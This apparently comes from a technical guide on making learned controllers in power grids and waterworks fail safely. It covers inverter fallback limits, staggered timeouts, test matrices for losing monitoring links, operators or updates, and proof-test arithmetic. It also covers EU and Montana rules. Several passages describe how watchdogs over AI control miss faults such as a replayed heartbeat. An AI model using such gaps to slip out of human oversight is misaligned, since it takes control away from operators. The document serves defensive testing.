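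Binding rules are now close. NERC's first standards for computing loads passed their final ballot in October 2026 (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). They would apply to loads of 50 megawatts or more. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the federal regulator, FERC, in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM did not expect NERC's requirements for staying connected through a disturbance until 2027. PJM's own version would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026).

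### What small generators do without a link

Many utilities send limits to solar inverters and batteries through the IEEE 2030.5 protocol. The utility's server provides a schedule of limits and a default that applies when no scheduled limit is active. An Australian version of the protocol supports "flexible export" schemes in South Australia, Victoria and Queensland, according to SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2024). These schemes let a home export more electricity when the local network has room for it.

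BSGIP's *CSIP AUS v1.2 explainer May 2025 release* (2025), a guide from an Australian grid research programme, explains what happens when a site loses its link to the utility. The site first completes the limits it has stored. It must be able to store at least 24, which last two hours if each covers five minutes. It then moves to the default by 16.67% of its rated power per minute, unless the utility has set another rate. The guide forbids an immediate drop because it could cause power swings. It also advises utilities to make each schedule drift towards the default, since thousands of homes may run out of stored limits at the same time.

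In South Australia, SA Power Networks' *TS129 Small EG Connections Technical Requirements* (2025) allows flexible customers to export up to 10 kilowatts per phase and fixed customers either 1.5 or none, depending on the area. A flexible customer gets the fixed limit whenever the communications link is unavailable. *Dynamic Exports* (2023), from the state's Department for Energy and Mining, instead describes a 1.5-kilowatt limit that applies if communications don't return within a reasonable time. The lower limit could therefore take effect at different times under the two descriptions, so a network planner should test what the installed inverters actually do.

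A low default can also increase exports. On a sunny day with little demand, the utility may have cut the flexible limit to zero. If 50,000 homes then fell back to a limit of 1.5 kilowatts each, they could add 75 megawatts to a grid that already had too much power.

The American connection standard, IEEE 1547, requires a generator that changes control mode to adjust its output smoothly over 5 to 300 seconds, but a new power limit normally has to take effect within 30 seconds. If the fallback is simply a lower limit, a whole fleet of generators could comply with the standard and still cut its output within 30 seconds.

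### From one step to a slope

Suppose 50,000 inverters are each exporting 5 kilowatts when they lose their link, and their fallback limit is 1.5. Supply falls by

50,000 × (5 − 1.5) = 175,000 kilowatts, or 175 megawatts

This figure is for midday. The panels export no power at night, so the fallback has no effect, and a test after dark would miss the problem.

The size of the grid determines how much a step of 175 megawatts matters. On an island grid with 1,000 megawatts of generation, it is 17.5% of supply. With the inertia constant of 4 seconds used earlier, the frequency would start to fall at 50 × 0.175 ÷ 8, or about 1.1 hertz per second. It would reach 49 hertz, where relays may start disconnecting customers, in under a second unless something slowed the fall. On a grid of 20,000 megawatts, the initial fall would be 20 times slower and ordinary reserves could probably make up the difference.

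Spreading the same loss evenly over ten minutes reduces it to 17.5 megawatts a minute, which gives other generators time to increase their output. The inverters can do this without any communication if each waits a random time between zero and ten minutes before falling back. About 5,000 inverters would then fall back each minute, and chance would rarely change that minute's loss by more than half a megawatt.

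A ramp alone is less effective. At the Australian default rate, an inverter rated at 5 kilowatts takes 4.2 minutes to fall to 1.5 kilowatts, so the fleet loses 42 megawatts a minute. If the inverters are rated at 10 kilowatts but are exporting 5, the ramp takes half as long and the fleet loses 83 megawatts a minute. Adding a random delay of up to ten minutes to the ramp keeps the loss at or below 17.5 megawatts a minute and avoids a sudden drop in output at any one house.

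### What each remedy costs

These are the main remedies for the same fleet of 5-kilowatt inverters:

| Remedy | Loss of supply | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 17.5 MW a minute | Some homes export too much for 10 more minutes | The local network can't wait that long |
| Ramp at the Australian default | 42 MW a minute | A slower response, and equipment with adjustable output | The device can only switch on or off |
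| Ten groups with timeouts a minute apart | A step of 17.5 MW every minute | Someone has to assign the groups and maintain the list | Replacement devices arrive with factory settings |
| Two different models, each on half the fleet | A step of 87.5 MW if one fails | Two sets of tests, spares and training | Both models depend on the same service |
| At most 100 MW on one fallback | A step of up to 100 MW | A second service, or a limit on new customers | Nobody knows what the devices share |

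Random delays are probably the best starting point because they are inexpensive and need no central list. But each device has to generate its own delay. If the supplier's software starts every random-number generator from the same value, all 50,000 inverters will have the same delay. Designers also have to include the delay in the time budget. Ten extra minutes of export may be acceptable for a street transformer that heats up slowly, but a chlorine pump should stop at once.

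The fixed five-second delay introduced after the Blue Cut fire prevents a brief distortion from tripping an inverter. But if the frequency really stays low for six seconds, every inverter with that setting still trips at the same time.

Variety is expensive and may achieve little, as Blue Cut shows. When manufacturers replayed the fault, one inverter model calculated the false low frequency, so a more varied fleet might have reduced the 700 megawatts lost to that error. It would have done less to prevent the 450-megawatt pause, because most installed inverters used the same voltage limits, whoever made them. Learned models from two suppliers can likewise share weaknesses if the suppliers used the same training data or rent the same cloud.

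A cap on shared capacity is harder to arrange, but it still works if the delays are faulty. If the grid can tolerate a sudden loss of 100 megawatts, one fallback may cover at most 100,000 kW ÷ 3.5 kW, or about 28,500 of these inverters. The fleet then needs at least two groups with separate triggers. Grid operators keep reserves for the largest single loss they expect, but a storm could stop a power station and cut the internet in the same minute, so the cap should leave room for both losses. Only the grid operator can set the cap, and suppliers would have to disclose which cloud service, model version and certificates each device uses.

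Suppliers should also stagger the expiry dates of models. If a supplier installs one model in all 50,000 homes and its permission to run ends on the same day everywhere, the expiry is a common-cause event that makes the whole fleet fall back that day. Spreading the dates over 30 days reduces the daily change to about 6 megawatts. A recall for a dangerous defect can't wait a month, but it can usually be spread over ten minutes.

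### Coming back together

When the link or the voltage returns, it returns for every device at once. Under IEEE 1547's default settings, a generator that has tripped waits until voltage and frequency have been normal for 300 seconds, then raises its output over another 300 seconds. Small sites may instead return in a single step, after an extra random delay of up to 300 seconds. For 50,000 inverters of 5 kilowatts each, the random delay spreads the return over five minutes, so they add about 50 megawatts a minute instead of 250 megawatts at once.

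After an inverter loses its connection, SA Power Networks requires 60 seconds of stable connection before export control resumes. This prevents a response to very brief reconnections, but if a cloud service recovers for two minutes and fails again, the whole fleet may raise its exports and then cut them. A longer, random wait would prevent most of these swings, but some exports would be lost. Data centres that are switched back to the grid manually are less likely to return in the same second, though their operators may all decide to return once the grid looks healthy. PJM has not yet proposed its rules on ramp rates.

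The server can also fail if too many requests arrive at once. If 50,000 devices ask for a new schedule in the same second, it may reject most of them, and those devices will all try again. BSGIP recommends sending routine messages at random offsets and waiting longer before each retry, with part of the wait chosen at random. Spread evenly over five minutes, the 50,000 requests would arrive at about 167 a second.

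Learned models can also all resume control at once if each needs the two hours of good data mentioned earlier. The supplier should hand control back to a small group of sites first and wait to see how they behave. If the model has a fault, the other sites will still be on their fallback.

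## Test the failures and decide whether to accept the system

Richmond's water plant had batteries to close its filter valves in a power cut, and the state's consultants blamed the 2025 crisis on the utility's failure to test them. The fallback for a learned model can also sit unused for years. To test it, staff have to cause a loss of oversight on purpose, in each state the plant might be in, and watch what the process does.

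### The test matrix

A test matrix has a row for each loss and a column for each operating state. The six losses are the monitoring link, the operators, the update channel, and each pair of these. For the waterworks tank, six states would be a reasonable start, giving 36 cells: an ordinary night, peak demand, a burst main, one pump out of service, a restart after a power cut, and whatever unusual state the model tends to steer the tank into.

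Engineers have to find the states the model tends to put the plant in. Suppose the model lets the tank run down to 350 cubic metres every evening and refills it on cheap night-time electricity, while the old level controller always started the pumps at 1,000. Nobody would have seen the fallback start from 350. Engineers can simulate a year of operation with the model, count how often the tank reaches each level, and compare the counts with the plant's records from before the model was installed.

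Cutting the link completely is the easiest fault to inject and probably the least informative. A link can also deliver data late, repeat an old message, or carry plausible but false values. The link is involved in 18 of the 36 cells, and testing each of those with all four faults takes 72 tests. The other 18 cells take one test each, for a total of 90.

How long a test runs also matters. For 44 hours in 2019, TenneT's frequency controller used a reading that had stopped updating, and a one-hour test might well have shown nothing wrong.

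Before each test, engineers should write down the fault they will inject, the response they expect, the time limit and the pass criterion. The criterion should concern the water, since a log can truthfully record "fallback active" while the pumps stand still. Here are four cells for the tank, with levels in cubic metres and flows in cubic metres an hour:

| Loss and state | Injected fault | Expected response | Time limit | Pass criterion |
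|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link, ordinary night (level 1,400, demand 200) | Unplug the link | The level controller and a fixed chlorine dose take over | 40 seconds | Level stays between 990 and 1,610 for 24 hours |
| Link, the model's preferred state (level 350, demand 500, pumps off) | Keep resending the control room's last heartbeat | The PLC detects the repeated number, and the level controller starts the pumps | 100 seconds to full flow | Level never falls below 322.5 |
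| Operators, peak demand (level 1,400, demand 500) | Leave the hourly prompt unanswered and hold the level reading at 70% | The PLC compares the reading with the flows, fixes pumping at 350 and calls a crew | 20 minutes to detect the false reading | A crew arrives within three hours of the call and finds more than 850 in the tank |
| Link and updates, normal running | Isolate the tank for 12 days, with the model's expiry date on day 8 | The level controller runs throughout, and the model stays out when the link returns | 40 seconds to hand over | The PLC rejects no good reading, and a person approves a current model before it resumes |

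A watchdog that counts messages but ignores their sequence numbers would pass the unplugging test and fail the repeated-heartbeat test. The margin in that test is small, because customers draw about 14 cubic metres in 100 seconds with the pumps off, leaving 336 cubic metres. The 12-day test is long enough to expose the clock drift described earlier.

### From simulation to drills

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to start on equipment built for testing, where crude tests allow quick repetition, and then to use more realistic systems that are still outside production. These include hardware in the loop, where a real controller runs a simulated process. The waterworks' own PLC, for instance, would read a simulated level and switch simulated pumps. Only after enough of this should the AI enter production for further tests. For a plant, the full sequence might look like this:

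| Stage | What happens | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software stands in for all the equipment | Errors in logic, and dangerous states | Anything the simulator's equations leave out |
| Hardware in the loop | The real PLC controls a simulated tank | Late messages, bad counters, wrong timeouts | Sticking valves, pressure waves |
| Factory acceptance | The supplier demonstrates the finished cabinet to the buyer | Missing functions, wrong software versions | Problems with the site's own network and sensors |
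| Site acceptance | The team repeats the main tests on installed equipment | Crossed cables, valves that move the wrong way | Problems in rare weather or demand |
| Advice only | The model calculates set points that nobody applies | Bad advice on live data | Effects of the model's own actions |
| Planned live disconnection | Staff cut the link while the model is in control | Breaks anywhere in the chain, including the people | Faults that appear only in a storm or an attack |
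| Repeated drills | Staff repeat the cut, sometimes unannounced | Worn parts, faded skills, unrecorded changes | Events that nobody thought to rehearse |

Simulation can be badly misleading. The robot monitor that Jäger and colleagues built passed every run of its first simulation but failed on the real robot. Repeating a few simulated cells on the real tank would therefore be more useful than running another thousand in software.

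The advice-only trial doesn't test a model in the states that its own operating habits would create. The old level controller is still running the pumps, so the tank never drops to 350. Three months of flawless advice is decent evidence about how the model behaves on ordinary days, but almost none about how it would behave in those states. Engineers should next give the model control within narrow limits, then widen them as the tests at each new level succeed.

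If the live disconnection starts with 1,100 cubic metres in the tank, pumps stuck at 600 cubic metres an hour with a demand of 200 would overflow it in 2.25 hours, and pumps stuck off with a demand of 500 would empty it in 2.2 hours. Someone standing at the pumps therefore has about two hours to step in in either case. That person needs a telephone that doesn't use the severed link and a rule for ending the test, such as taking over by hand if the level falls below 900 cubic metres or rises above 1,700. Staff should also check the chlorine trip beforehand with a sample of known concentration, because the test may need it.

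The first cut can be on a weekday morning with everyone warned. Later ones should include nights, and at least one should last a whole weekend, because holding the night-time flow causes no problems until morning. The 12-day test should run on the hardware-in-the-loop rig, where a failure spills no water. The rig's clocks have to run at normal speed, because jumping them forward would not reveal drift.

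### Published fault tests on learned controllers

*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) notes that few studies have examined fault injection on reinforcement learning. Most of the relevant work on water systems, power grids and process plants was done in simulation.

Wafi (2026), in *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems*, simulated an unstable system whose commands travel over an unreliable link. At each step k, the system follows

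x(k+1) = A·x(k) + η(k)·B·v(k)

where x is its state, v is the command, and A and B describe how the system responds. η is 1 if the command arrives and 0 if the link loses it. Partway through the run, the system also became more unstable than before. A reinforcement-learning controller, trained only on the original system, settled faster and with less oscillation in the conditions it had trained on. An adaptive controller, which adjusts its own gain by a fixed rule with a stability proof, coped better with lost commands and with the changed system.

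This fits the general worry about unfamiliar conditions, but the comparison was uneven. The adaptive controller received acknowledgements showing whether each command had arrived, and the learned one did not, so some of the gap may come from that missing information rather than from the learning. The simulation also lost commands independently of one another, whereas real links tend to lose them in bursts, so its results may overstate how well both controllers would perform in practice.

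*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tested a learned simulator that lets operators compare plans for a treatment plant. The researchers hid recent sensor readings in 64 randomly chosen test windows. A short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2%. The longest outage, which affected several sensors, raised the ammonium error by 6.3% and the nitrate error by 9.6%. These results are encouraging for gaps in the data, but the simulator can handle gaps because missing values are marked as missing. Readings from a sensor stuck at a believable value would not be marked.

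Language-model agents have also been tested on simulated faults. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, asked agents to recover from faults in a batch mixing unit and a stirred chemical reactor. The agents proposed corrective actions, tried them in a simulator of the plant, and passed them to fixed checks against interlocks and operating limits. If the agents found no acceptable plan within a set time, a safety fallback took control. The agents used two small OpenAI models, now old, and found valid plans fast enough for both processes. The main result concerns recovery from plant faults, so a buyer of such a system should still disconnect the agents mid-plan and check that the timeout passes control to the fallback.

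Studies of electricity networks have varied both the communications and the measurements. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) found that trained voltage controllers with more communication kept more of their performance under measurement errors of 0.5% and 1%. Each level of communication had its own controller, so the study is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting what happens when a link drops. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) also tested a controller whose description of the grid was wrong. A test matrix can easily miss that fault because every sensor and cable is working.

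Two methods from car testing would transfer well. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes recording a fault-free "golden run" on a hardware-in-the-loop rig and comparing it with runs that contain a fault, such as a faulty speed sensor. The test equipment alters signals on the vehicle's network in real time, so engineers don't have to modify the software under test. *FaultGene* (2026) describes delaying sensor timestamps by controlled amounts and counting any delay beyond the model's tolerance as a lost frame. At the waterworks, engineers could delay the level reading by 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds to find the delay at which control starts to get worse.

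### How many trials are enough

As with a model inside a safety function, about 300 independent trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that a fallback fails less than 1% of the time. Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that it fails less than 10% of the time.

One failure raises the required number of trials to 473. In practice the team will want to repair whatever failed, and then the count has to start again because the earlier trials tested a different system.

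An automated test rig that takes ten minutes per trial can run 300 trials in about 50 hours. A single plant that runs one disconnection drill a month would need 25 years. At the same rate, the 40 pumping stations from the earlier example could complete 300 drills in under eight months, but they run the same software, so a shared programming error could make all 300 drills pass or all 300 fail. Their drills are better evidence about cables, batteries and crews than about the software.

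Unplugging the same cable 300 times in one afternoon would not give 300 independent trials. The trials also have to sample the conditions in which real losses of oversight happen. Spread over the 90 tests in the matrix, 300 trials come to about three per test, and three trials without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 63% for that test.

Trials are more useful for the fallback than for the neural network, because an engineer can read the level controller's logic, predict how it will behave, and use the trials to confirm the prediction. An engineer can't predict a neural network's behavior by reading it, so it makes sense to spend most of the test effort on the watchdog, the monitor and the conventional controller, and to assume the worst about the model's output.

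### How often to test the trip

Trials of the fallback don't reveal whether the chlorine trip still works, since a good test never activates it. The trip needs its own proof test. Suppose its relay has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, meaning a failure that leaves it unable to act and gives no sign. A failure between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

average PFD ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

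With yearly tests, or 8,760 hours, this is 0.0044. With tests every five years it is 0.022.

If the waterworks relies on its operators, its PFD must be at most 0.02. With tests every five years, the relay alone would exceed that limit. If the waterworks leaves the operators out of the calculation, the limit is 0.002 and even yearly tests are too infrequent. Testing every three months gives a PFD of about 0.0011 for the relay, which leaves about 0.0009 for everything else, including the analyser and the contactor.

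The formula assumes a perfect test. If the test finds only 90% of the dangerous failures and the rest stay hidden until someone replaces the relay after ten years, the average with yearly tests rises to

0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0083

which is nearly double. Pressing the test button on the relay is a test of this kind, because it skips the analyser. A better one feeds the analyser a strong chlorine sample and checks that the dosing pump stops.

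### When the model or the plant changes

Test results apply only to one version of the model, one set of equipment and one range of conditions. Retraining the model leaves the proof tests valid, along with any handover test that assumed the worst possible output. It invalidates the results of the advice-only trial and the search for preferred states, since the new version may tend to keep the tank in a different range of levels. A new pump has nearly the opposite effect, because the model's weights stay the same but the calculated limits of 322.5 and 1,990 depended on the old pump's speed. New software in the PLC puts almost every cell in doubt.

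Some changes happen without a formal request. A telephone company replaces a copper line with a mobile router, a housing estate raises the evening peak to 560, or a technician lengthens a timeout after a week of false alarms. Annual drills catch some of these changes. A plant can also store the settings that each test relied on and have the PLC raise an alarm when a current setting no longer matches the stored one.

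A model that keeps learning on site changes every day, so its test results are out of date almost immediately. The claim that the system fails safely must then depend on limits outside the model, which engineers can test whatever the model has learned.

### What an assessor should ask for

Zheng and colleagues warn that a strong benchmark score for a model doesn't establish that the whole system fails safely when conditions change. An assessor should start with the fallback, and ask for:

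- the test matrix with every result, including the failures and what the team did about them
- the recorded water level from a live disconnection, next to the level that the calculation predicted
- software versions and settings for each test, and proof that the plant runs the same ones today
- a log of real gaps on the link, with the timeout that engineers derived from it
- proof-test records showing the condition of the trip before anyone cleaned or adjusted it
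- a list of what the model, the fallback and the trip share, down to power supplies and the room they stand in

Another useful test is to ask the night-shift operator to remove the model from control immediately. If the operator has to phone someone for the password, the testers should record that as a finding.

A weak safety case tends to lead with average accuracy. A record with no failed tests is also a bad sign, because it more likely means the tests were easy than that the system is perfect. The assessor should also be suspicious if every test cut oversight off cleanly during office hours, if the simulator was trained on the same data as the model, or if the safety calculation gives credit to operators who have never rehearsed.

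The owner can accept the system with conditions. Suppose everything passes except the repeated-heartbeat test at 350 cubic metres. The owner could accept the model on condition that it hands over at 600 cubic metres until the fault is fixed, which would mean losing some cheap electricity. The owner should treat any untested state as a failure until there is a result, and could set a similar condition for it. If the link tests fail at every level, the model can still advise.

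After accepting the system, the plant has to add the new failure states to its safety procedures and incident plans, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend, because the night shift will use those documents rather than the test report.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act cover human oversight and robustness. They apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for this kind of infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in the Act.

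*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to monitor it, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state while it is in use. The article doesn't mention a broken communication link. A watchdog that removes the model when nobody can reach it seems a natural way to comply, but that is an interpretation.

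The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fail-safe plan is optional. Systems that keep learning after sale must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

It is harder to tell whether the waterworks model is high-risk. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from guidelines that were still in draft in September 2026, lists an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk. A tool that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, because other equipment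 handles the core safety functions. Some of the page's examples of anomaly detection on power grids are high-risk and others are not, though their wording differs only slightly.

The chlorine trip can't detect a dose that stays slightly too low for a week, so an owner would have only a weak argument that the trip puts the dosing model outside the class too. An owner would be wise to plan for the duties to apply.

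Two exceptions could matter more than the definition. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, says that the infrastructure category covers only owners that a government has designated as critical entities, so the same model could be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another. Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Before the first update, an owner should settle with a lawyer whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Before the amendment, Nannini and colleagues had listed the boundary between expected adaptation and "substantial modification", a related term in the Act, as one of the difficulties for agents.

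### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

The US state of Montana has a law on AI that controls critical infrastructure, but some descriptions of it are based on an early draft. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) would have required users of such AI to test a policy with a fallback mechanism and a plan for keeping control of the facility without the AI, and to review the policy every year. It would also have required the ability to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

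The final text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only that the owner write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, when writing it. A plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The duty covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. This version is now section 2-10-205 of the state's code (Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025)). A Montana waterworks could therefore comply with this section without ever having disconnected its model.
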